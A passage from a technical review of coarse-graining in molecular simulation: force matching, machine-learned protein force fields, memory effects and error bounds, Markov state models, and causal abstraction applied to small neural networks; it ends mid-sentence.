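Nobody can evaluate the sum for a real protein in water, so modellers choose a flexible formula or a neural network for *U* and fit it. Force matching compares the force **F**<sub>*I*</sub> that *U* gives for each of the *N* beads with the force **f**<sub>*I*</sub> on that bead in the fine simulation. It minimises the average squared difference over the fine model's equilibrium states:

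χ²(*U*) = ⟨ (1/3*N*) Σ<sub>*I*</sub> |**F**<sub>*I*</sub>(*M*(**r**)) − **f**<sub>*I*</sub>(**r**)|² ⟩

Wang and colleagues split this score into the error in the mean force, which is zero when *U* equals *W*, and noise, which is the variation in the fine force among fine states with the same coarse state. The noise depends on the map but not on *U*, so even a perfect coarse potential has a positive score, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The noise is zero only if the bead positions alone determine the forces, so it also gives some idea of how far the description is from closure.

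Relative-entropy minimisation compares probabilities instead of forces. Apart from a term that *U* cannot change, it minimises

*S*<sub>rel</sub>(*U*) = Σ<sub>**R**</sub> *p*(**R**) ln [*p*(**R**) / *p*<sub>*U*</sub>(**R**)]

where *p*<sub>*U*</sub> is the distribution that the coarse model produces. For any parameter θ of the potential, the slope is

∂*S*<sub>rel</sub>/∂θ = (1/*kT*) (⟨∂*U*/∂θ⟩<sub>fine</sub> − ⟨∂*U*/∂θ⟩<sub>coarse</sub>)

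so fitting stops when the two simulations agree on the average of ∂*U*/∂θ. The second average requires a new coarse simulation after each adjustment, whereas force matching can work from the fine data alone. Jin and colleagues note that both methods arrive at *W* if *U* can take any form. If its form is restricted, they generally settle on different compromises.

Neither method can supply information about states that the fine simulation never reached. *A Hybrid Bottom-Up and Data-Driven Machine Learning Approach for Accurate Coarse-Graining* (Liebl and Voth, 2025) models an HIV enzyme made of two identical halves, which stayed together throughout the all-atom simulation. Standard relative-entropy minimisation kept strengthening the attraction between the halves long after the structure was right, because the data put no upper limit on it. Liebl and Voth added a penalty that pulled the average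 binding energy towards −25 kJ/mol. The penalty worked without making the structure less accurate, but the target has to come from an experiment or an assumption, so the model is no longer purely bottom-up.

### What pairs of beads leave out

*U* is traditionally a sum of terms for pairs of beads, plus a few for bonds and angles. *W* rarely has that form, even when the fine energy does. The discarded atoms respond to all the beads around them at once, so the effective force between two beads depends on where the others are.

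Lesniewski, DeLyser and Noid (2026), in *Progress toward a Better BOCS*, reduced each water molecule to a single bead and fitted three potentials by force matching. Two had only pair terms. Of these, the one fitted to bulk liquid was almost entirely repulsive, and the simulated water vaporised at 1 bar. The other, fitted to a slab of liquid surrounded by vapour, gave a liquid that was 28.9 percent too dense. The third potential was also fitted to bulk liquid, but it included a term for local density, a weighted count of the neighbours around each molecule. It gave a liquid whose density was only 0.1 percent too low.

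With the extra term, the interaction between two molecules depends on their surroundings, which is impossible with a single pair potential. At the distance of a hydrogen bond, the effective energy is about −12 *kT* when both molecules have the fewest neighbours seen in the all-atom simulation. It rises to about +1 *kT* when both have the most, and the molecules then have no tendency to stay at that distance.

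Jin and colleagues use "representability" to mean how well a coarse model reproduces the fine model's properties. Structural representability concerns the arrangement of the particles, which the third water model still gets wrong. Each molecule's nearest neighbours are less ordered than in all-atom water. All-atom water also forms four pronounced layers beside an attractive wall, but the coarse model's first layer is much too weak. The wall acts only on each molecule's centre of mass, where the bead sits, so an exact *W* would have predicted the layers. The error therefore comes from the approximation to *W*, not from the map.

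Thermodynamic representability concerns quantities such as pressure and energy, and it can fail independently of structure. When Lesniewski and colleagues held the vaporising model at the correct volume, its molecules were arranged almost exactly like those of the third model. Yet at 1 bar the vaporising model is a gas, while the third model is a liquid of nearly the right density. Jin and colleagues trace such failures to the discarded coordinates. The usual formula for pressure involves every atom, so applying it to beads omits the hidden atoms' contribution.

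Even when *W* is exact and gives all the right probabilities, the usual formulas can give wrong answers if we treat *W* as an energy. In the two-state example at the lower temperature, the system spends 60 percent of its time in states of energy 1 *kT*, so its true average energy is 0.60 *kT*. The average of *W* is −0.23 *kT*, which has the wrong sign.

### Learned force fields on new proteins

A neural network can take all the bead positions as input at once, so it does not need to break *W* into pairs. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule they reduced to five beads. A sum of separately fitted terms for distances, angles and torsions missed some of the molecule's stable shapes and added several that do not exist. The network reproduced all the main stable shapes. It also captured the folding and unfolding of chignolin, which the sum of terms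 could not.

That network covered one molecule at a time. In *Machine learning coarse-grained potentials of protein thermodynamics*, a single network covers twelve proteins, all in its training data. The harder question is transferability, meaning how well a model works for molecules or conditions outside the data used to fit it. In *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model*, Charron, Bonneau and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulations of 50 small protein domains and about 1,200 pairs of smaller fragments, then applied it to proteins whose sequences were only 16 to 40 percent similar to anything in the training data.

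In coarse-grained simulations, two proteins of 54 and 73 amino acids folded from fully stretched chains into their correct structures. All-atom simulations of these proteins would take too long to show folding and unfolding. A peptide that is disordered on its own formed a helix next to its natural binding partner but not next to an unrelated protein, although the training data contained no protein complexes. For mutations of the protein ubiquitin, predicted changes in stability correlated with laboratory measurements at *r* = 0.63, which is comparable to all-atom methods. The mean error was 1.25 kcal/mol. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of folded to unfolded molecules about eightfold, so the predictions are better for ranking mutations than for estimating how much of a protein will be folded.

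The model also gets some proteins clearly wrong. It makes the unfolded state of BBA, a protein of 28 amino acids, more stable than the folded one, and it makes disordered proteins too compact. Charron and colleagues trained the model at only one temperature and do not expect it to work at others.

Venturin and Clementi (2026), in *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins*, measured the errors that appear when the temperature changes. They trained one model of chignolin at 320 K, another at 380 K, and a third on data from both temperatures. The third model's potential depends explicitly on temperature, and its design forces the energy and entropy to obey the thermodynamic relation between them. The table gives the free energy difference between the folded and unfolded states in kcal/mol, where a positive value means the folded state is favoured.

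| Model | 300 K | 350 K | 400 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-atom reference | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.02 |
| Trained at 320 K | 2.55 | 0.70 | −1.52 |
| Trained at 380 K | 3.04 | 2.10 | 0.07 |
| Temperature-dependent | 2.34 | 1.56 | 0.27 |

At 400 K, the all-atom protein is folded between three and four times as often as it is unfolded, but in the model trained at 320 K it is unfolded almost seven times as often as it is folded. The temperature-dependent model gets the more common state right throughout, but it seems to exaggerate the effect of heat. Its value falls by 2.07 between 300 and 400 K, compared with 0.78 in the reference. The reference values are uncertain by up to 0.77, so the true gap may be smaller.

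None of these models reproduces the barrier between the folded and unfolded states well. Venturin and Clementi attribute this to force matching, which mainly improves the fit where the protein spends most of its time, and the protein rarely crosses the barrier. Poor forces on the barrier can also give the wrong balance between the folded and unfolded states. The difference in *W* between two stable states is the mean force added up along a path from one to the other, which has to cross the barrier. A modest error there can raise or lower *W* across one entire state relative to the other, even if the forces within each state are nearly perfect.

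In *Hessian Matching for Machine-Learned Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics*, Murdeshwar, Shashi and colleagues (2026) also trained on curvature, which is how the forces change as the beads move, to get more out of the same data. They tested nine proteins, all from the training data, and measured the mismatch between the coarse and all-atom distributions along the slowest motion, where zero is perfect agreement. The mismatch fell from 2.23 to 0.40 for chignolin but rose from 2.90 to at least 3.91 for BBA. They report better results on eight of the nine proteins, but that count uses the better of two versions of the method for each protein, and some of the gains are smaller than the variation between repeated simulations. For the largest protein, with 80 beads, the best mismatch was still 3.84. These networks are a real improvement on pair potentials, but they do not yet reliably reproduce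 even the equilibrium statistics they are meant to match.

### The right statistics at the wrong speed

Even a model that got all the equilibrium statistics right could get the motion wrong, which is a failure of dynamical representability. In the two-state example, let the system move from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.147 per step and back with probability 0.1. In the long run it spends 60 percent of its time in state 2, as it should. With probabilities of 0.0147 and 0.01 that share is the same, but each change takes ten times as long on average.

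The same freedom exists in real simulations. Wang and colleagues moved their beads according to the rule

**x**<sub>*t*+τ</sub> = **x**<sub>*t*</sub> − τ(*D*/*kT*) ∇*U*(**x**<sub>*t*</sub>) + √(2τ*D*) **ξ**

where τ is a short time step, **ξ** is random noise and *D* is a diffusion constant. For small enough steps, the equilibrium distribution depends on *U* and the temperature but not on *D*, which sets only the speed. Neither force matching nor relative-entropy minimisation determines *D*, because both fit only *U*.

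Guenza uses ethane to explain why molecules tend to move too fast in coarse models. Ethane consists of two CH<sub>3</sub> groups joined by a bond. In the atomistic model, one group can rotate against the other only by crossing energy barriers between three preferred positions. If each group becomes a single round bead, the barriers vanish and nothing slows the rotation. In larger systems, the same smoothing can make diffusion orders of magnitude too fast. This speed is much of the appeal of coarse models, since a short simulation can cover what would take an atomistic one far longer.

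Multiplying all the times by a constant would correct the motion only if coarse-graining had sped up every process by the same factor. There is no reason to expect this, because the map removes some barriers but leaves others, and discards the atoms responsible for friction and memory. A coarse model can therefore give every arrangement of a molecule the correct probability and still be wrong about how long each change takes or which happens first.

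## How far do coarse-grained dynamics drift from the fine dynamics?

In the 1960s, the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori independently found an exact equation of motion for the variables that a coarse-grained model keeps. Their method, the Mori-Zwanzig formalism, eliminates the discarded variables instead of ignoring them, so it involves no approximation. For the beads of a molecular model, Rudzinski (2019), in *Recent progress towards chemically-specific coarse-grained simulation models with consistent dynamical properties*, gives the result as

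d**P**/d*t* = −∇*W*(**R**(*t*)) − ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> Γ(*t* − *s*) **V**(*s*) d*s* + δ**F**(*t*)

where **R**, **V** and **P** are the positions, velocities and momenta of the beads. The term with *W* is the mean force, the downhill slope of the potential of mean force. The integral is the memory term, a friction that depends on how the beads moved in the past. The kernel Γ sets how much each past moment counts, and in general it also depends on where the beads are. The last term, δ**F**, is a fluctuating force. It looks random to anyone who sees only the beads, but the starting positions and velocities of the hidden atoms determine it.

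Di Pasquale, Hudson and Icardi (2018), in *Systematic derivation of hybrid coarse-grained models*, note that the exact equation for the coarse variables is no easier to solve than the full system. It is useful because it separates the influences of the discarded variables, so a modeller can see which influences an approximation omits. Coarse models that follow only the mean force omit memory and fluctuations, which together slow the coarse-grained particles.

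### Eliminating one of two variables

A system with two variables already contains all three terms. Let

*x*′ = −*x* + *y*

*y*′ = *x* − *ky*

and suppose that the coarse model keeps *x* and discards *y*. The constant *k*, which is greater than 1, sets how quickly *y* settles down. Treating *x* as a known input, we can solve the second equation:

*y*(*t*) = e<sup>−*kt*</sup> *y*(0) + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> e<sup>−*k*(*t*−*s*)</sup> *x*(*s*) d*s*

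Substituting this into the first equation removes *y*, but the rate of change of *x* now depends on every earlier value of *x*. Integrating by parts gives the Mori-Zwanzig form:

*x*′(*t*) = −(1 − 1/*k*) *x*(*t*) − (1/*k*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> e<sup>−*k*(*t*−*s*)</sup> *x*′(*s*) d*s* + e<sup>−*kt*</sup> [*y*(0) − *x*(0)/*k*]

With *x* held fixed, *y* would settle at *x*/*k*, and the force on *x* would then be the mean force, −*x* + *x*/*k*. The integral opposes recent changes in *x*, and the effect of each change decays over a time of about 1/*k*. The final term depends on how far *y* started from its resting value, and it decays at the same rate.

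Dropping the memory term and the fluctuating force leaves *x*′ = −(1 − 1/*k*)*x*, so *x* decays at the rate 1 − 1/*k*. The full system has two decay rates, the solutions of *r*² − (*k* + 1)*r* + (*k* − 1) = 0, and after a short time only the slow one matters. A compromise is to keep the memory term but treat it as instantaneous friction. If *x*′ hardly changes during a time 1/*k*, the term is roughly −*x*′(*t*)/*k*², and the decay rate becomes (1 − 1/*k*)/(1 + 1/*k*²).

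| *k* | True fast rate | True slow rate | Memory dropped | Instantaneous friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.11 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 0.382 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

Dropping memory makes the decay about 1 percent too fast when *k* is 10 and 31 percent too fast when *k* is 2. The error depends on scale separation, which is a wide gap between the time the discarded variables need to settle and the time over which the kept variables change. When *k* is 10, *y* follows *x* so closely that *x* nearly determines it, but when *k* is 2, *y* lags behind, and its lag carries information about the past of *x*.

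Most bottom-up molecular models use a single friction constant. Rudzinski points out that this assumes friction has no memory and is the same for every arrangement of the beads. In some polymers and liquids, the assumption holds well enough that a single rescaling of time corrects the motion. Di Pasquale and colleagues found constant friction inadequate even for a one-dimensional chain of particles with a standard formula for the forces between atoms. Friction that varied with the particles' positions improved the equilibrium properties, but the more complex dynamical properties required either true scale separation or an explicit memory term.

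### A bound that holds at all times

Legoll and Lelièvre (2009), in *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations*, proved a bound on the error from dropping memory. Their fine model moves downhill on an energy landscape with thermal noise and no momentum, like the beads of Wang and colleagues. The coarse variable ξ can be any smooth function of the fine state, such as the angle between two bonds. Its exact equation of motion contains hidden variables, so Legoll and Lelièvre replace each term that contains them with its average over all fine states with the same ξ, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. The resulting closed equation, called the effective dynamics, has exactly the right equilibrium statistics.

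They measure its error by *E*(*t*), the relative entropy between the true distribution of ξ at time *t* and the one that the effective dynamics gives. If both start from the same distribution of ξ, then at every later time

*E*(*t*) ≤ (*M*²/4*m*²) (λ² + *m*²β²κ²/ρ²) [*H*(0) − *H*(*t*)]

Here β is 1 divided by the thermal energy, and the other quantities have these meanings:

- ρ measures how fast the hidden variables forget their starting point while ξ stays fixed. It is the constant in a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that their relative entropy from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−2ρ*t*/β</sup>. The theorem needs one positive ρ that works for every value of ξ.
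- κ measures coupling. It is the largest rate at which the local force on ξ changes as the hidden variables change.
- *m* and *M* are the smallest and largest steepness of ξ as a function of the fine state. λ is the largest relative deviation of the squared steepness from its average among fine states with the same ξ.
- *H*(*t*) is the relative entropy of the whole fine system from its equilibrium. It never increases, so the square bracket never exceeds *H*(0), and the bound does not grow with time.

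If ξ is one of the original coordinates, then *m* = *M* = 1 and λ = 0, and the bound reduces to (βκ/2ρ)² [*H*(0) − *H*(*t*)]. The bound is zero when κ is zero, because the hidden variables then do not affect the force on ξ and the description is closed, as in a lumpable chain. It can also be small when the hidden variables do affect the force, provided ρ is large enough that their influence averages out before ξ has moved far. This is scale separation, and the theorem does not require labeling variables as fast or slow beforehand.

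The two-variable system meets these conditions if we add equal thermal noise to both equations. Then κ = 1 and ρ = β*k*, so *E* is at most *H*(0)/4*k*². Because the system is linear, we can also calculate the true error. The starting distribution is the equilibrium one, shifted either in *x* (with *y* moved to its new resting value) or in *y* alone. The table gives the largest error over time as a share of *H*(0).

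| *k* | Limit from the theorem | True error, *x* shifted | True error, *y* alone shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.0013% | 0.055% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 0.62% | 1.9% |

The bound is three to five times the true error when the disturbance is in the hidden variable. When *y* starts at rest, the bound is 10 times too high for *k* = 2 and nearly 190 times too high for *k* = 10. If the relative entropy is *E*, the probability of any event is wrong by at most √(*E*/2). When *H*(0) is 1, the bound therefore limits the error in probability to 3.5 percentage points for *k* = 10 and 18 points for *k* = 2. A bound of 2 or more on *E* is useless because it allows an error of 100 points.

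Real molecules can easily exceed that. The constants κ and λ are worst cases over all fine states, so a region the molecule rarely visits can make them large. If a hidden part of the molecule has to cross its own energy barrier, ρ becomes tiny and the bound becomes very large. A large bound is justified if the hidden part influences ξ, but too pessimistic if that influence is negligible in practice. *Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry* (2025) describes the constants as hard to estimate in practice. The bound is also too pessimistic at long times, when both distributions approach the same equilibrium and the true error vanishes. Legoll and Lelièvre cover that regime with a separate estimate that shrinks exponentially.

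A more basic limitation is that *E*(*t*) compares distributions one moment at a time. A coin tossed once and left on a table and a coin tossed again every second both show heads with probability one half at any moment, but their histories are very different. Legoll and Lelièvre consider the distribution over whole histories the most relevant criterion in practice, because it determines how long a molecule stays in each state. *Pathwise estimates for an effective dynamics* (2016) bounds the distance between trajectories under similar assumptions, but only over finite time intervals.

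### Adding momentum, and jumping between states

The original theorem allows only one coarse variable, but ten beads have thirty coordinates. Duong, Lamacz and colleagues (2017) extended it to any number of coarse variables in *Quantification of coarse-graining error in Langevin and overdamped Langevin dynamics*. They also found that fast hidden variables do not remove the λ² term. If ξ is a curved function of the coordinates, the relative-entropy bound can stay large even with perfect scale separation. Another measure of distance avoids this problem, but its bound grows exponentially with time.

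Duong and colleagues also treated Langevin dynamics, in which particles have momentum, as in ordinary molecular simulation. Starting from matching coarse distributions, they obtained

*E*(*t*) ≤ κ² *t* *H*(0) / 2α

where α, like ρ, is large when there is scale separation. This bound grows in proportion to time. If it stands at 0.02 after one nanosecond, it reaches the useless value of 2 after 100 nanoseconds, and proteins take far longer than that to fold. The proof also requires the coarse variables to be weighted sums of the atomic coordinates, plus constants. Bead positions qualify, but angles and distances do not.

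For Markov chains, Hilder and Sharma (2023), in *Quantitative coarse-graining of Markov chains*, build the effective dynamics in the same way. The rate of jumping from one group of states to another is the average of the fine rates, weighted by each state's equilibrium share of its group. Their bound is

*E*(*t*) ≤ *E*(0) + (*C*/√α) √(*H*(0) − *H*(*t*))

where α now measures how quickly the chain equilibrates inside its slowest group, and *C* does not depend on time. Hilder and Sharma say it is unclear whether this general bound is sharp. They prove a better one for chains in which jumps within groups are faster than jumps between groups by a factor 1/ε. Over any fixed period, the error is then at most proportional to ε, provided that the coarse starting distributions match and give every group a positive probability. *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains* (2026)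 removes the requirement that one log-Sobolev constant hold for all values of ε.

One of their examples has four states in a row, numbered 0 to 3. The chain jumps in either direction at a fast rate *r* between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, and at rate 1 between 1 and 2. The natural groups are {0, 1} and {2, 3}. In the effective dynamics, an imbalance between these groups decays at rate 1. The true slow rate is *r* + 1 − √(*r*² + 1), which is 0.950 for *r* = 10 and 0.995 for *r* = 100, so increasing *r* tenfold cuts the error about tenfold.

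If we now group 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, every state leaves its group at rate *r*, so the chain is lumpable and the coarse description is exact. The theorem does not apply, because the chain cannot get from 0 to 3 without leaving the group and so never equilibrates within it. The theorem's bound depends on how fast the chain equilibrates within groups, so it misses that the coarse dynamics are closed here because of symmetry. The exact description also omits the slow crossing between the two halves of the chain, which is usually what a modeller wants to predict.

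### Comparing timescales in practice

Since the constants are rarely available, modellers mostly test kinetics by simulation. In *Some remarks on free energy and coarse-graining*, Legoll and Lelièvre (2010) measured residence times, or how long a molecule stays in one stable shape before moving to another. Their test molecule has three atoms, A, B and C, joined by two stiff bonds, and it switches between a narrow and a wide angle at B. They described it with either the angle or the squared distance between A and C. Both variables distinguish the two shapes, and both effective models reproduce the equilibrium statistics exactly.

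At the lower of two temperatures, the average residence time over 15,000 runs was 5,836 time units for the angle model and 5,784 for the full molecule. When the model used the squared distance between A and C instead, its residence time was 1,373 units, compared with 5,833 for the full molecule. That distance changes both when the angle slowly opens and when the stiff bonds rapidly vibrate, whereas the angle doesn't respond to small changes in bond length. *Learning collective variables that respect permutational symmetry* calls this property of the angle the orthogonality condition and uses it to guide the training of a neural network that finds coarse variables.

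The accuracy of the coarse-grained dynamics depends on the noise strength as well as the choice of variable. In the test of the squared distance at the higher temperature, the full molecule's residence time was 0.709, compared with 0.219 for the effective dynamics and 2.744 for a model that used the same free energy with constant noise. The effective dynamics were therefore about three times too fast, and the constant-noise model was almost four times too slow.

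For larger molecules, intuition is a poor guide to which variables are slow. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Yang, Templeton and colleagues (2023) choose the coarse-graining map by its VAMP score, calculated from simulated trajectories. The score is high when the coarse variables' current values correlate strongly with their values after a chosen delay, so it is higher for maps that keep slow motions.

The first test case was a chain of four beads, with stiff springs at the ends and a soft spring in the middle, to be reduced to two beads. A criterion that minimises lost information kept the first two beads, and with them a fast vibration. A criterion based on the size of movements kept the two end beads. A map that also averages in the two middle beads preserved the slowest motion better than either, and had the highest VAMP score.

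Yang and colleagues then modelled a protein of 40 amino acids as a network of identical springs. There are 82,251 ways to divide it into five consecutive groups, few enough to score them all. For maps with four beads, they compared the three slowest timescales with those of the full network. The map with the best VAMP score reproduced all three accurately, and the maps that scored best on the other criteria were significantly less accurate. A spring network has no energy barriers, so it is an easier case than a folding protein. But its coarse energy is known exactly, so the test isolates the effect of the map.

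Friction is also harder to measure when the fast and slow timescales are not well separated. Modellers commonly estimate it by adding up the correlations of the fluctuating force over time until the total levels off. With good separation, the fast correlations die out when the slow motion has hardly begun, so the total holds steady for a while. Rudzinski explains that in an ordinary simulation the total eventually falls back to zero, so the estimate depends on when modellers stop adding. Holding the beads still during the measurement avoids this but can introduce other errors when the timescales are too close together, as they often are in models with small beads.

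Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Dynamics with Spatial Disorder and Non-Markovian Memory*, studied systems in which part of the hidden detail never settles, because each particle moves through its own fixed, rugged landscape of energy traps. In a one-dimensional test, they generated 64 landscapes and ran 100 trajectories of 4,000 steps in each. They fitted a standard memory model with a single average landscape, which reproduced the early motion only by using an overly strong memory kernel to account for the trapping. Because the effect of memory fades while the traps remain, the modelled particles escaped and spread too far at long times. A model that treated the landscape as a separate unknown matched the true spread far beyond the period used for fitting.

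The same thing happened in a simulated glass-forming liquid of 1,000 particles, with 4 percent of them pinned in place. Some particles stayed trapped much longer than others, but the standard model predicted no lasting differences between them. A good match over a short record therefore cannot rule out hidden variables that take longer than the record to change.

### The Chapman-Kolmogorov test

Another common approach divides the possible shapes of a molecule into states and counts how often it moves from one state to another within a lag time τ. The result is a Markov state model, whose transition matrix *T*(τ) lists the probability of each move. If the states really form a Markov chain, two steps of length τ must give the same probabilities as one step of length 2τ, and in general

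*T*(*n*τ) = *T*(τ)<sup>*n*</sup>

The Chapman-Kolmogorov test compares the two sides. Modellers estimate the left side directly from the trajectories and calculate the right side from the model.

The three-state chain from the discussion of lumpability shows how the test detects memory. The chain moves to C with probability 0.1 from A and 0.3 from B. If A and B are merged into M, 15 percent of the steps that start in M lead to C over a long run. The merged model therefore predicts that a chain in C will be back in C two steps later with probability 0.15. The real probability is 0.20, which is the chance of leaving M just after entering it.

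When the test fails, modellers can choose different states or lengthen τ until the memory has faded, though a longer τ means losing events shorter than τ. They also need trajectories long enough to contain the slow moves. Weare and Dinner (2026) report in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* that atomic simulations reach about 10 to 100 microseconds, while the transitions in their molecular examples take from a millisecond to several hours. For the slowest processes, there may be no direct estimate to compare with.

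### Changing the hidden variables

Residence times, VAMP scores and the Chapman-Kolmogorov test all compare spontaneous motion, so a coarse-grained description can pass them and still mispredict how the coarse variables respond when someone changes the hidden ones. In the coin-flip chain of Rosas and colleagues, for example, the hidden position within a group determines the next coarse state. When the chain's four states are equally likely, every entry of *T*(τ) is one half at every lag, so the coarse description passes the Chapman-Kolmogorov test exactly.

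Scale separation only partly prevents the coarse dynamics from drifting from the fine dynamics. In the two-variable system without noise, if *x* starts at 1 and *y* is set to 3 instead of its resting value of 1/*k*, *x* rises at first, although the coarse model predicts that it will fall. By the time the fast motion has died out, *x* is 31 percent higher than it would have been without the change if *k* is 10, and more than twice as high if *k* is 2. For large *k*, a change of size *d* in *y* shifts *x* by about *d*/*k*, so a big enough change makes the coarse model inaccurate however large the scale separation is.

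The theorems can cover such a change, because they allow the hidden variables to start away from equilibrium. The change loosens the bound by increasing *H*(0), which in the two-variable system grows with the square of the shift in *y*. Setting a continuous hidden variable to one exact value makes *H*(0) infinite, so the bound gives no limit. In a finite Markov chain, *H*(0) stays finite. Placing the chain in a state with equilibrium probability *p* makes *H*(0) equal to ln(1/*p*), so the guarantee is weakest for states that the system rarely reaches by itself. The theorems cover only a single change, after which the system runs freely. They don't cover holding a hidden variable at a chosen value, because that replaces its equation of motion, and the effective dynamics use averages derived from the original equations.

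## What does causal abstraction demand?

Experiments on networks often hold an activation at a chosen value, and the bounds on drift do not cover such interventions. Causal abstraction starts from them and pairs each intervention on the fine-grained model with one on the coarse-grained model.

### Exact transformations

Most later definitions build on the one that Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. A causal model, for them, consists of equations, probabilities for the outside influences, and a list of the interventions that the modeller allows. A coarse model *H* is an exact transformation of a fine model *L* if a map τ from fine states to coarse states and a map ω from fine interventions to coarse interventions satisfy

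τ(*P*<sub>*L*</sub><sup>do(*i*)</sup>) = *P*<sub>*H*</sub><sup>do(ω(*i*))</sup> for every allowed intervention *i*

Here *P*<sub>*L*</sub><sup>do(*i*)</sup> is the distribution of fine states after the intervention *i*, and τ turns it into a distribution of coarse states. This is the same commuting square as before, applied to probability distributions.

The map ω must cover every intervention on the coarse model's list and preserve order. If one fine intervention extends another by setting more variables, its coarse counterpart must extend the other's counterpart. Suppose the coarse variable is *X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub>, and *X*<sub>1</sub> is normally 1. Setting *X*<sub>2</sub> to 0 fixes the sum at 1, and setting *X*<sub>1</sub> to 0 as well changes it to 0. The second fine intervention extends the first, but setting the sum to 0 contradicts setting it to 1, so the order rule excludes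 this pairing.

One of their theorems shows when averages make good coarse variables. Let *n* variables *W*<sub>*j*</sub> influence *m* variables *Z*<sub>*i*</sub> through linear equations with coefficients *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>. A coarse model that keeps only the two averages is exact if every *W*<sub>*j*</sub> has the same total effect *a* on the *Z*s, and its equation is then

average *Z* = (*an*/*m*) × average *W* + noise

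If one *W* had a larger total effect than another, two settings with the same average *W* could lead to different average *Z*s. The theorem also requires each intervention to set all the *W*s, all the *Z*s, or both. Setting a single *W* doesn't fix the average, so that intervention has no counterpart in the coarse model.

Another theorem concerns linear systems that settle into a final state under constant outside influences. The coarse model describes only that state, and each intervention holds some variables at fixed values forever.

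### Deriving the interventions from the states

Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) showed that exact transformations are too easy to find. Suppose two models each have only one possible set of outside conditions, and no intervention that changes anything is allowed. Only one state of each model then ever occurs. If τ sends every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even if they describe unrelated systems. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the outside conditions. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the problem in a different framework, where consistency does not depend on the probabilities.

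The freedom to choose ω can also make two models with different causal structures count as descriptions of each other, which is a further problem. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, *X*<sub>2</sub> copies *X*<sub>1</sub> in one model, and the two variables are unrelated in the other. Suppose the only allowed interventions set *X*<sub>1</sub> in the copying model and set both variables to the same value in the other. If ω pairs these interventions and τ leaves every state unchanged, all the outcomes match.

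They solve this by deriving ω from τ. A fine intervention fixes some variables and leaves the rest open, so it is compatible with a set of fine states, which τ maps to a set of coarse states. If these are exactly the coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, then setting those variables to those values is the intervention's counterpart. Otherwise it has no counterpart. In their voting example, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the coarse variables include each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group sets its total. Fixing one vote in favour only limits the total to between 1 and 33, so that intervention has no counterpart.

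With ω derived in this way, *H* is a τ-abstraction of *L* if

τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)) = *H*(τ<sub>*U*</sub>(*u*), ω<sub>τ</sub>(*i*))

for all outside conditions *u* and all allowed interventions *i*, where τ<sub>*U*</sub> translates the outside conditions. Every coarse state must also correspond to at least one fine state.

For a strong abstraction, the allowed interventions can't be chosen for convenience. Every possible intervention on the coarse model must have a fine counterpart, and the equation must hold for every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart. Many sensible descriptions fail this test. For example, the fine variables might be an object's mass, speed and height, and the coarse ones its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so by the rule its coarse counterpart is to do nothing. But changing the mass at a given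 speed and height changes the energies, so the equation fails. The description is still a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set all three fine variables together.

Another example has a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and two coarse variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so setting one count can restrict the other.

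A constructive abstraction rules out such overlaps. It is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable depends only on its own separate group of fine variables, and some fine variables may belong to no group. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues break this down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. A nutrition example in *Neural Causal Abstractions* by Xia and Bareinboim (2024) uses all three operations. It drops the restaurant where someone ate, merges carbohydrate, fat and protein into one variable, and treats meals with the same calories as equal, so that 5 grams of carbohydrate and 5 grams of protein both count as 20 calories. The coarse model is correct only if a meal's effect on body mass depends solely on its calories.

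Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong but not constructive. These examples do not clearly refute the conjecture, because Beckers and Halpern never specified the conditions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still presents the claim as a conjecture.

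### Two networks that both hold *a* + *b*

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied a version of causal abstraction called constructive abstraction to neural networks. To show the limits of probes, they built a tiny network that contains the sum of two of its inputs but never uses that sum. The following pair of networks is based on the same idea.

Both networks compute *h* = *a* + *b* and output *a* + *b* + *c*. Network 1 gets its output by adding *h* + *c*. Network 2 also computes *k* = *b* + *c* and outputs *a* + *k*. The hypothesis is that the network follows the algorithm "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" and stores the first sum in *h*.

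| On the input (1, 2, 3) | Coarse model | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Output after setting the first sum to 9 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

A probe would read *a* + *b* perfectly from *h* in either network. But only network 1 implements the algorithm with *h* as the first sum, because nothing in network 2 depends on *h*. Network 2 does implement "add *b* and *c*, then add *a*", with *k* as the stored sum and *h* left out of the mapping.

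Network 1 is small enough to check completely. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, *h* can take 19 values and there are 1,000 inputs, which makes 19,000 runs.

### How wrong is almost right?

Suppose network 1 has a fault and outputs 0 whenever *h* is 18. The hypothesis is then false as an exact abstraction, though it still describes most of what the network does. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure such failures by the distance between the two routes around the square:

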